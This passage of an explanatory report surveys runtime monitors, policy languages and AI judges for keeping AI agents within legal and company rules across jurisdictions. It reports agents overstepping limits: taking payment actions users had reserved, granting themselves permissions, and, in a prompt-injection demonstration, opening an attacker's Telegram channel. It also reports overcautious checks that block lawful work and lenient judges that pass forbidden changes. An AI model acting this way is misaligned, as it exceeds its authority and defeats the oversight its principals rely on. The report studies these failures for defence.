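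Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't make it enforceable by a monitor that can only halt the program. "Deliver within 24 hours" is a safety property because the violation becomes final when the time runs out, but halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor can't prevent the violation. By Schneider's theorem, every rule that these monitors can enforce is a safety property, but they can't enforce every safety property. Software can enforce only part of the rule on keeping purchase records. For five years it can refuse every command to delete them, but it can't make the retailer keep paying for the storage.

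Later research considered more powerful monitors. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can insert actions or suppress them without halting the program, and *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that monitors with both powers can enforce some duties to act. For example, if the retailer's agent fails to pass on an erasure request, the monitor could send it instead. This works only for actions the monitor controls. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes models that separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. When agents deal with another company, many important actions are at best observable. The retailer's software can ask the German firm to erase a record, but it can't delete the record from the firm's servers and may be unable to confirm the deletion.

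### Languages for permissions and duties

Companies often write fixed rules in a policy language so that they can change a rule without rewriting the agent. Two common policy languages are Cedar, which Amazon developed, and Rego, which the open-source Open Policy Agent uses. *Deontic Policies* argues that both are good at deciding whether to allow an action but have no built-in way to express what must happen afterwards. For example, if an agent may install software only if it then notifies the head of security, someone using Cedar or Rego has to write a separate rule that checks for the notification and connect the two rules by hand. The paper groups XACML, an older standard, with these languages, but an XACML policy can return an obligation along with its decision, which the enforcement point must then carry out.

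AgenticRei's language has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation. In the software example, the permission to install carries the obligation to notify. When the engine permits the installation, it returns the obligation to the agent as text along with the tool's result. Another component sets a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

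The language model can still ignore that text, so, as Schneider's theorem suggests, there is no guarantee that the obligation will be met. But the company knows when an obligation is unmet and can send a person to deal with it. Under Cedar or Rego, someone would have to build that tracking separately.

AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a class of things. A ban on reading protected health information automatically covers children's cancer records if the system's catalogue lists them as a type of health record. A ban on exporting personal data would cover the contact file if someone has classified it as personal data.

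The prototype made each decision in less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on a single machine. The paper supports its claims about the language with worked examples rather than error rates. The prototype checks only whether a credential names a trusted issuer and does not verify the issuer's signature.

### What the tests found

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested a simpler rule language in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In the paper's example, if an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, the software pauses and asks the user. The software can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider its plan. If the model reconsiders, the agent's next action is not deterministic, even though the check is.

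The researchers gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the requested flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

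In tests, a household robot agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them.

These are good results for known hazards. But the researchers wrote the code agent's rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results don't show how the rules would handle an unforeseen one. The code test also used only risky instructions, so it doesn't show how often the rules would block ordinary work. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazards, and kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to check their rules.

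*Progent* (2025) presents a system that limits agents to the tool calls their task requires. Rules can allow or forbid a tool call based on its arguments, and specify what happens instead if Progent blocks the call. A company can add Progent to the agent's tools or run it as a separate program between the agent and its language model. A language model can also write rules for each request and revise them as the agent works. For example, the purchasing agent might start with permission only to search, and gain permission to contact a seller after finding one.

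Those revisions weaken the case for calling the system deterministic. The engine applies its current rules in a fixed way, but a model sets those rules, partly based on tool results that an outsider may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious instructions in a tool result could cause the system to loosen its own restrictions. It adds that handwritten policies are error-prone, even with Progent's tools for finding type errors and overlapping conditions. Progent checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't stop an agent from revealing a customer's name in an ordinary text reply.

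### A monitor for data protection

C-Trace, a monitor that Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built for the GDPR, is closer to the problem of the contact file. It labels each event in a dialogue with the types of personal data involved and the purpose, and then applies four rules to the history:

- The agent may process data for a purpose that requires consent only if the person has already given consent for that purpose.
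- Every purpose must be one that the company has declared.
- A tool call may include only the types of data that its purpose requires.
- After a person asks for erasure, the agent may not disclose that person's data.

The monitor accepts consent only from the application's own record, such as a box the user ticked. Typing "I already consented" does not satisfy the consent rule.

The tests covered shopping, airline, medical and banking agents, all running on one small model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers configured the agents not to refuse requests, so any protection had to come from the monitor. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues and 100 lawful ones. Without a monitor, the shopping agent broke the consent rule in every dialogue designed to make it do so. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data, still let 98% of those attacks succeed, because it checks each event without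 considering earlier ones. A keyword filter blocked 98% of ordinary banking requests, which legitimately contain sensitive details. C-Trace stopped every violation and blocked no lawful dialogue. Its typical check took about two microseconds.

The monitor's perfect score follows by construction if the data labels are correct and the rules match the definition of a violation, as Kahani and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested it with faulty labels. When they removed 10% of the labels at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of the violations in a category. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, it blocked up to 16% of lawful dialogues. At a 50% error rate, these figures rose to 60% and 54%. They used simple text patterns to produce the labels, and a real classifier would make other kinds of mistakes, so the reliability of the whole system depends on how well software can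 classify free text.

The researchers also asked a language model to judge a sample of violations using the text of the GDPR. Its judgments matched their classification in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of those about consent, where the law is less clear. C-Trace implements one reasonable reading of the GDPR, and another company's lawyers might prefer a different one.

C-Trace also leaves out much of what matters in the invented purchase. None of its four rules covers sending data outside the European Union or organisational duties such as reporting a data breach. The erasure rule prevents later disclosures, which is the part of erasure a monitor can enforce under Schneider's theorem, but it doesn't establish that anyone deleted the data. Applying the consent rule in Singapore would require the German firm's consent records, because the people in the file never dealt with the retailer.

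The tests show that policy languages can differ less in practice than in design. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same four rules in Rego, and its verdicts matched C-Trace's on all 720 test histories. Rego keeps no memory of earlier events, but it can still apply a rule about them if other software supplies the history.

### The same verdict can be wrong every time

If a developer mistranslates a law into code, the check repeats the mistake in every case. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to turn four short legal statements into code. Three of the resulting programs ran and looked right but expressed the wrong rule. One statement required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface,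 so it would calculate a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station. In another case, the model's comment in the code stated the correct result of a test, but the program returned the opposite.

Wiles found all three errors only later, while preparing the paper. The study used one old model, four statements and a single judge, so it can't provide an error rate. But it shows that running a program and reading it over may not be enough to catch such errors.

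The sanctions check earlier in this section has a mistake of this kind. American sanctions also apply to companies in which sanctioned people together own at least 50%, even if the companies themselves aren't on the list. `check_payee` checks only the account holder's name, so it would return ALLOW for a company that is covered only because of its owners. To apply this ownership rule, it would need reliable ownership records, which may be in a country that doesn't publish them.

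Other legal rules can't be stated exactly enough to translate into a fixed check. A check can confirm that the retailer and the German firm have signed the European Union's standard contract terms for sending data abroad, but it can't decide whether those terms protect people well enough in this case. That requires a legal judgment about the data, the recipient and the laws of Singapore.

A correctly coded check can also fail because its inputs are out of date. The purchasing agent in Reid and colleagues' example read its spending limit only once, and it overspent because the company's access system had a lower limit by the time it closed the deal. A fixed check that used the old limit would have approved the purchase, and an auditor who reran the check with the recorded inputs would have got the same result.

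Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation before committing. They also suggest that both agents first send a structured statement of the terms for their principals to review. Reading the limit at the last moment, as `check_limit` does, removes most of the risk. The limit could still change between the check and the payment, but a clearance period would give the retailer time to cancel.

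Some facts can go out of date while a task is running. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that software can check permitted working hours once, before a task begins, but an agent that started a long task five minutes before closing time would pass and could then work through the night.

A label can also be wrong from the start. If the German seller labels its file as company data when it contains the names of individuals, an export check that relies on the label will return ALLOW. A signature on the label would show who supplied it but not whether it is true.

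### Actions that never reach the check

A check also has no effect on actions that bypass it. Schneider required that the monitor receive every relevant step and that the program be unable to alter the monitor. He warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. An agent that can write code may create new ways to send. Kaptein and colleagues therefore assume, but do not prove, that a company has built its system to intercept every relevant step.

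Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs hid instructions in material that an agent read. The agent then added a chat connection that let an attacker send it messages over Telegram. A rule that covered only a company's official message tool would not have applied to those messages. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting agents to an approved list of tools and connections, which is easier to enforce than a list of everything forbidden.

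When another company runs the agent, the deployer may have no enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues note that some outside services provide logs but no way to intercept an action, so a check can detect a violation only after it has happened. The retailer is in this position with the American payment agent. It can check the order before handing over the task, but after that it depends on the payment company's checks.

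### Could governments publish the code?

Official code could prevent some errors in translating law into software. At present, each public authority, company and software vendor makes its own version of the same law. In a 2026 consultation on "Law as Code", the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explores having governments authorise and publish versions of their laws that software can execute, with links to the original text. The original text would remain legally binding, and the code would not decide individual cases. The code would also mark the parts of a law that require discretion instead of turning them into fixed rules.

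An official version of the American sanctions rule could help the payment company. It could include the ownership test, and if one company found an error, the government could correct it for everyone. But an official error would also affect everyone until someone noticed it.

As long as the legal text is binding, a court can find that the official code misstates it, so the OECD goes too far when it claims that Law as Code "eliminates the translation gap". A company that relied on the code would then need further legal protection, such as a statutory defence. Official code also can't supply missing facts or determine whether the seller has labelled its file correctly. Each government would publish only its own law, so the retailer would still have to work out which countries' code applies to the purchase and what to do if those rules conflict.

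Companies can avoid translation for some of the rules they make themselves. Wiles proposes writing certain contracts as code from the start, so that the program an agent follows is the agreement itself. The retailer could do this with its $50,000 limit, because it decides what the limit means and can change it at will. It could also agree with the German firm on delivery terms written in code. Neither company can do this with the rule on exporting personal data, because European courts ultimately decide what that rule means.

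## Can the rules of several jurisdictions be combined?

Software can combine the prohibitions of several jurisdictions fairly easily, because a company can usually obey all of them by not acting. Duties are harder to combine. If one country requires a company to keep a record and another requires it to delete the same record, doing nothing breaks one of the two laws.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

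A fixed check tests one rule, but four rules apply to the retailer's purchase, so the software needs a way to turn several verdicts into one. There are four basic methods:

- Every rule must allow: the action goes ahead only if each rule returns ALLOW.
- Any denial wins: the action goes ahead unless some rule returns DENY.
- One rule has priority: its verdict stands, whatever the others return.
- Disagreement goes to a person: unless the verdicts match, the software treats the outcome as undetermined and refers it.

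"Every rule must allow" and "any denial wins" differ when a rule returns no verdict because it doesn't cover the action. The table applies all four methods to the retailer's $50,000 limit and the European Union's rule on exporting personal data.

| Spending limit | Export rule | Every rule must allow | Any denial wins | Spending limit has priority | Disagreement goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
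| Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Refer |
| Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny | Refer |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Allow | No verdict | Deny | Allow | Allow | Refer |

The $48,000 price is within the spending limit, so the spending check returns ALLOW. Suppose the two companies have no lawful ground for sending the file to Singapore, so the export check returns DENY. Giving priority to the spending limit would allow an unlawful export, since a company's policy can't override the law. Referring the disagreement to a person holds the file back, but that person's approval can't make the export lawful. Referral only helps if there is still something to decide, such as whether the companies' contract terms protect people well enough.

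Suppose the German seller has wrongly labelled the file as company data, so the export rule returns no verdict. "Any denial wins" would let the file go. "Every rule must allow" would stop it, but would also stop nearly everything else, since the Singapore rule on keeping records never returns a verdict on whether to buy something. The policy language Cedar uses an intermediate rule, that an action needs at least one permission and no prohibition, but this wouldn't catch the wrong label either.

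Giving one rule priority over another makes more sense within a legal order that has a settled ranking. European Union law, for example, takes precedence over conflicting German law. No such ranking exists between the laws of the European Union, Singapore and the United States.

### The strictest verdict

AgentBound combines the verdicts of three authorities. As *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* explains, one authority determines what the agent may access, another applies rules that its owner has signed, and the third describes what the action would do on the receiving site, including whether anyone could reverse it. The strictest verdict wins. In the terms used here:

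```
combined verdict = max(v1, v2, ..., vn),   where ALLOW < REFER < DENY
```

The software gets the same result whatever order it evaluates the rules in. Adding a rule either leaves the result unchanged or makes it stricter. The retailer can therefore add a new Singapore prohibition without working out how it interacts with every German one.

AgentBound combines limits in the same way. If one authority caps a purchase at $50,000 and another at $40,000, the cap is $40,000. Obligations accumulate, so if one authority requires a manager's approval and another requires the agent to remove customers' names, the agent must meet both requirements before it can act. The manager's approval satisfies only the first authority's review requirement and can't override another authority's denial.

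Combining checks also increases wrongful refusals. If four independent checks each wrongly block 5% of lawful purchases, together they block about 18.5% of them (1 − 0.95⁴).

### When refusing breaks the law

Choosing the strictest verdict can still break the law, because some laws make refusal an offence. The European Union's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A German firm that turned away an Iranian customer because of those sanctions could break European law, while dealing with the customer could expose it to American penalties. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if it would otherwise suffer serious harm, but no rule for combining verdicts could produce that permission.

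Duties are also hard to combine. AgentBound lets an action go ahead only when the agent has met every accumulated obligation. If two obligations contradict each other, the action never happens. That is reasonable before a purchase, but a duty to erase data usually arises afterward, when it is too late to block the purchase.

Suppose that a year after the sale, a woman in Munich whose details are in the file objects to the retailer's marketing and asks the retailer to erase her data. The GDPR generally entitles her to have it erased. Singapore law requires the retailer to keep records of the purchase for five years.

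Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR exempts data from erasure if a company needs it to comply with a legal obligation, but only an obligation under European Union or member-state law. The German seller could therefore keep a sales record that German tax law requires, even if it named her. On that wording, the retailer couldn't use the exemption for its own record of the same sale, because its duty to keep that record comes from Singapore law.

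The retailer might instead rely on Article 17(3)(e), which exempts data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The text doesn't limit the exemption to claims in European courts. If the retailer were suing the German firm over faulty contacts, it could probably keep the entries in dispute. But a general duty to keep records for five years is not a legal claim. The other exemptions, which cover matters like free expression, public health and scientific research, don't suit a marketing list.

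So no exemption clearly covers the Singapore duty. But the two laws may not conflict, because they probably concern different documents. Singapore's Companies Act requires records that explain a company's transactions, and a contract, an invoice and proof of payment would normally do that. The contact file is the product the retailer bought, so the retailer can probably delete the woman's entry from it and keep the invoice.

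### Real and apparent conflicts

Two laws really conflict only if no available action satisfies both. If American law permits a sale that European law forbids, a company can obey both by not selling. The erasure conflict would become real if the contract had sample entries attached, including the woman's, and Singapore law required the retailer to keep the complete original. If a redacted copy were enough, the retailer could obey both laws by removing her entry.

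One way for the retailer to avoid a conflict between rules is to refuse to buy the file, but it might then give up a lawful purchase. Refusing no longer helps once the file is in Singapore.

It could also split the transaction, which works here because it changes who holds which data. For example, it could store invoices and contact details in separate systems, so that erasing a person's details doesn't affect a record it has to keep. Or it could leave the file in Germany and pay the German firm to send its advertisements. The retailer would not receive the names, although it might still share legal responsibility for the mailing.

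A company can at least record any conflict that remains. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose a conflict registry in which a company lists the conflicting requirements, the jurisdictions involved, the nature of the conflict, how it currently handles it and what risk remains. An entry for the erasure problem could require the retailer's software to send any request involving a purchase record to a lawyer. The entry would also help the retailer show a regulator that it had considered the problem, but it wouldn't excuse breaking either law.

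Lawyers need to check the entries. A matrix that Kurtz and Krawiecka built to accompany the registry compares European, American and Chinese duties. It rates trade secret protection in Europe and the United States as directly incompatible with China's requirement to file information about algorithms. But trade secret law mostly gives a company the right to stop others from misusing its secrets, so a company that files its own secrets with a Chinese regulator takes a commercial risk without necessarily breaking a duty. The duties do conflict if the secrets belong to a supplier and the company has promised to keep them confidential. The matrix also cites Article 4 of the AI Act, which is about AI literacy, for the Act's reach abroad, instead of Article 2.

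Nobody has yet tested the implementation plan for the registry and its wider framework in a long-term study, as Kurtz and Krawiecka acknowledge.

### Authority that can only shrink

Rules also have to keep applying when one agent delegates to another. A common principle is that an agent may pass on some or all of its authority but never more than it has. Suppose the payment agent needs a third agent to exchange Singapore dollars for US dollars.

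| | Purchasing agent | Payment agent | Currency agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Negotiate, accept an offer, exchange currency, pay sellers | Exchange currency, pay the German firm | Exchange currency |
| Limit | $50,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Expires | End of the month | Friday | Tonight |

If the payment agent tries to give the currency agent a limit of $60,000, a check rejects the delegation. The currency agent can't pay anyone, even if an attacker takes control of it.

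Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, state this principle formally. Each policy has one rule per tool, which sets the scope in which an agent may use the tool and the stage at which it may do so: now, after the user's approval, or never. At each handoff, the new policy must satisfy

```
P(i+1) ⊑ P(i)
```

which means that every rule in it has the same or a narrower scope and the same or a stricter stage. The agent can disable a tool by changing its stage to "never", but it can't omit a rule, since a missing rule might look like permission. *Computational Jurisprudence*, a 2026 preprint without peer review, also proposes a delegation calculus in which authority can only shrink.

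Blycha and colleagues call this limit a permission ceiling in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which checks each delegated credential against every credential above it. If the retailer revokes the purchasing agent's credential, the credentials derived from it also become invalid. A company abroad that hasn't learned of the revocation may keep relying on one of these credentials until it expires, so short expiry times limit the damage. Blycha and colleagues point out that a deal made in that period could still bind the retailer, because the agent may keep its apparent authority.

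Giving each agent less authority than the one that appointed it doesn't limit total spending. The purchasing agent could appoint two payment agents with limits of $48,000 each, both under the $50,000 ceiling, and together they could spend $96,000. To prevent this, the software can divide the budget between them or, as with split orders, keep a shared total.

### What gets lost in a handoff

Agents often delegate in ordinary language, and one agent can drop a restriction when it restates a task for another. Xu and colleagues built the MasDrift benchmark to measure this, using 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, a user asks the agents to check and prepare supplier payments but not issue them until the user approves. The agents have the tools to issue the payments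 without approval. There is no attacker, so any violation comes from the agents' ordinary attempts to finish the job.

Averaged over five models, a single agent carried out reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks. Networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%, and hierarchies in which supervisors assign work to other agents did so in 11.7%. The hierarchies also completed more tasks, about 97% compared with about 86% for the networks. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

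Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the user's restriction had reached the agent that acted. Over 70% of the losses it found in hierarchies occurred at the first handoff. They therefore blame restatement for the violations, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus, agents carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses in a comparison with human labels, far too few to explain the gap. Most of the agents that carried out reserved actions therefore seem to have done so despite receiving the restriction.

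Restatement mattered more in teams led by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge found lost restrictions in about 45% of the all-Sol teams' tasks, but Sol agents in hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1.0%. When Sol supervised agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9%. A company that tested Sol by itself would not have anticipated this higher rate.

The researchers then compared two defences. In both, a separate agent wrote a policy from the user's request, and software checked each tool call. One defence checked every call against the original policy, which was stored outside the team. It reduced violations with every model and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passed the policy from one agent to the next, and each agent could only narrow it. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the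 agents needed to make, and completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they passed on too little authority.

The rule that authority can only shrink therefore worked as a safeguard, but language models were poor at deciding how far to shrink it. A better design might use fixed templates, such as a standard set of permissions for making one payment.

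Checking against the original request is harder between companies. The American payment company would have to consult a policy that the retailer holds in Singapore, or receive a signed copy that the purchasing agent can't change. MasDrift didn't test this, since all its agents worked in one simulated environment. In the main tests of the defences, every request for confirmation was also approved automatically, so the results don't show what would happen if users refused some.

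### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Even if the combined rules keep every restriction, a series of permitted actions can break a rule, as with the bank's advisory and trading agents. Suppose the retailer plans to open a shop in Lyon on 3 March and does not allow any supplier to learn both the place and the date. The purchasing agent asks the German firm for contacts in Lyon. A week later, the retailer's advertising agent asks the same firm for a quote on a campaign starting on 3 March. Each message is allowed on its own, so combining the two verdicts gives ALLOW, but the German firm now knows both facts. To prevent this, a check has to combine the information in the two messages before giving a verdict.

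*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed for rules of this kind. It checks where things and data are or could go, what happened earlier, and what is written in the text. In one of the paper's military examples, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and changes the cargo description to mention ammunition. None of these steps is forbidden on its own, but crossing the line with that marking and cargo is. Only a monitor that combines location, history and text can stop the flight at the line.

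The monitor gives each kind of evidence one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. It uses the "presumably" verdicts when it relies on a rough method, such as matching keywords. The monitor then applies the strictest verdict, and the operator decides whether a presumed violation is blocked or referred to a person. The monitor tries each action on a copy of the simulated world first, so a refused action never takes effect.

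Of nine attacks, seven succeeded when only one kind of evidence was used, whichever kind it was, and three succeeded with the best pair. Using all three kinds and blocking presumed violations stopped every attack without refusing any of the nine lawful sequences.

In a larger simulation, a planner had to send an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility. It had the travel times but not the rules on sharing records. It broke a rule in 77% of 400 episodes without the monitor and in none with it, but deliveries fell from 100% to 85% of episodes. The monitor blocked at least one action in 308 episodes. In 80.5% of those, the planner still delivered the record lawfully, usually by choosing another facility or obtaining permission. In the other 60, no lawful facility was reachable, and the planner stopped without delivering the record.

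The planner was a fixed program that read the reason for each refusal and revised its plan, so the recovery rate may not carry over to language models. The test with a language model had only 12 episodes per condition. When the researchers inserted a malicious instruction, a small Llama model reached the forbidden result in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. But the monitor also refused an average of 4.6 actions per episode when there was no malicious instruction.

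The researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks, which favours the monitor. A larger set of randomised scenarios varied the details but used the same seven families of attack. The text check used a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by paraphrasing.

Kekatos and colleagues found problems in their own system that would also matter to the retailer. Three tools could place a record without passing the location check, and the agent could grant itself the permission it needed. They fixed the permission problem by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any that the agent issued to itself. Similarly, the purchasing agent shouldn't be able to certify that the retailer has a lawful basis for importing the contact file.

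### Checkpoints under separate control

AgentBound's method assumes that one service can collect all the verdicts. In the hypothetical purchase, none of the three companies would want another to have that role. In AULA, published in November 2026, each company instead runs its own checkpoint, which evaluates the company's internal rules and any rules it shares with the others by contract.

For important actions, the companies can agree on what Blycha and colleagues call a conjunction clause. The action needs a credential divided into shares, and each checkpoint releases its share only if its own verdict is ALLOW. The action goes ahead once the checkpoints have released the number of shares the clause specifies. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander could mobilise fifty or more armoured soldiers only by matching his half with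 the ruler's, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire.

For the contact file, the retailer's checkpoint would test the spending limit, the German firm's would test the export rule, and the payment company's would test the sanctions list. No company would have to show the others its internal rules. If the clause requires all three shares, any company can stop the deal because of a legal prohibition, a technical fault or a wish to renegotiate the price. If it requires only two, the retailer and the German firm could complete the deal even if the payment company's checkpoint refused it on sanctions grounds. The clause therefore has to require every share whenever a checkpoint enforces a law, unlike a vote among validators, where a majority may be enough.

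Without a conjunction clause, AULA compares the companies' records only after the action. A mismatch is recorded against both companies, and their contract determines what happens next. That may be adequate for a late invoice but not for an unlawful data export. Records from many agents can also reveal a combination of steps that breaks a rule. But if the companies use end-to-end encryption for their records, AULA can't detect combinations that appear only in the content of their messages, such as the place and date of the shop opening.

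Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and leave the detailed workings of the permission ceiling to a later paper. Even if AULA works as they intend, a complete set of shares will prove only that each checkpoint returned ALLOW.

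## How reliable are checks that estimate whether a rule was broken?

Some rules need judgement because no exact test captures them. Suppose the German seller's agent writes during the negotiation that everyone in the contact file has agreed to hear from business partners. If those people only signed up for one newsletter three years ago, the statement is misleading, but it contains no forbidden word for a fixed check to find. Fixed checks can also miss personal data in free text. Software can recognise an email address by its form, but "the head of purchasing at the bakery opposite Lyon station" may identify a person just as well.

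A probabilistic evaluator can judge such messages, but a company that relies on one needs to know how often it misses violations and how often it flags messages that break no rule.

### Judges, guard agents and compiled policies

The simplest design uses a language model as a judge. Software gives the model a message or a whole transcript, sometimes with the policy, and prompts it to decide whether a rule was broken. The model can only catch violations that are detectable from this input, so if it is given a single email, it can't take the agent's earlier steps into account.

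A guard agent checks another agent's actions and can use tools to do so. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes one such system, GuardAgent, which writes checking code from a policy and runs it. The code makes the final comparison exact, but a model still selects what to compare.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns the policy document into a probabilistic rule model before the agent starts work. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, extracts rules from the document and rewrites each one in formal logic, as a statement about yes-or-no facts such as "the file contains personal data". It then splits vague rules and merges duplicates, and experts can correct the result. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for that kind of action, uses search tools and smaller models to establish the facts, and runs code to test each rule.

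Each rule also has a weight, which the software learns from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. In simplified form, the decision works like this:

```
a = total weight of the rules satisfied if the agent acts
b = total weight of the rules satisfied if it does not act

P(act)     = e^a / (e^a + e^b)
P(not act) = 1 - P(act)

ALLOW if P(act) - P(not act) ≥ ε
```

The operator chooses the tolerance ε. Suppose it is −0.1 and two rules apply to sending the contact file. One requires a lawful basis and has a weight of 2, and the other requires a standard file format and has a weight of 0.1. If the lawful basis is missing, the difference is about −0.76 and ShieldAgent blocks the transfer. If only the format is wrong, the difference is about −0.05 and ShieldAgent allows it.

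The weights keep a trivial or badly extracted rule from blocking everything. But if the training examples gave a legal prohibition a low weight, the software could let a violation through. A company would do better to test firm prohibitions separately.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on web tasks such as shopping and managing software projects, using attacks that made an agent break its policies. Averaged over two types of attack, ShieldAgent was right in 91% of cases, compared with 83% for GuardAgent and 75% for GPT-4o prompted with the full policy. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases, while GuardAgent wrongly flagged 12.5%. Someone contesting a refusal also needs to know which rule it was based on, and ShieldAgent identified 90% of the broken rules, compared with 31.5% for the prompted GPT-4o.

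The attacks targeted rules that the researchers had already extracted from the policies, so they barely tested for violations of rules that the extraction missed. ShieldAgent also took over 30 seconds per case, about five times as long as the single prompt. When the researchers connected it to a working agent, the share of successful tasks that also complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on the software-project site, so about half of the successful tasks still broke a policy.

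### When violations are rare

In the first section's example of 1,000 purchases, most of the blocked purchases were lawful. The lawful share of blocked actions grows when violations are rarer. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 break a rule, and an evaluator detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of lawful actions.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
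| Lawful actions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5%, are real. Catching all 100 violations would raise that share only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. If ShieldAgent's false alarm rate of 4.8% carried over to single actions, the evaluator would flag about 4,800 lawful ones, and somebody would have to review them or turn the business away.

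Overall accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. The evaluator in the table is right 98% of the time, but software that allowed every action, and so caught no violations, would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Four verdicts on the same conversation

Im's study, published in November 2026, shows how much the choice of evaluator matters. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change bookings or orders under a written policy. Two models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version GPT-4.1 mini, worked through 90 tasks under four conditions, three times each, which made 2,160 episodes. Im scored every episode in four ways:

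- Native scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript.
- The same judge reads the transcript and the policy document.
- A "boundary evaluator", which uses no model, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The boundary evaluator agreed with native scoring on 76.1%. The judge's errors were mostly lenient, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. In one of these, the agent cancelled a booking at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

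To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's output. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 that were fully correct. Im then gave stronger judges the full transcripts of the same episodes.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
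| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made little difference to the weaker judges but made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but also wrongly failed nearly three quarters of the correct episodes. A company that had tested Sol without the policy and then added it to improve its verdicts would have made its system almost unusable.

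The boundary evaluator's perfect score on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks because the evaluator is given the answer to the hardest question, whether the agent should change anything. The study counts a change as forbidden only if the task did not call for one. Im suggests that a live service could specify in advance which types of request call for a change. That would work for some requests, but whether an airline should cancel a particular booking can depend on the fare and the timing, and the company wanted software to make that judgement.

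The boundary evaluator also missed 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong. Overall, people found 53 episodes with a wrong decision about changing data. Sol without the policy caught 34 of them, and the boundary evaluator caught 24. A strong judge can therefore find errors that a simple check misses, although this one missed more than half of the forbidden changes.

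People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators initially agreed on it in 65% of episodes, and in 74% after they met and settled on a narrower criterion. Both work for the same organisation, so their labels are not fully independent. None of the four main evaluators matched the labels better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

### Why the gates made no clear difference

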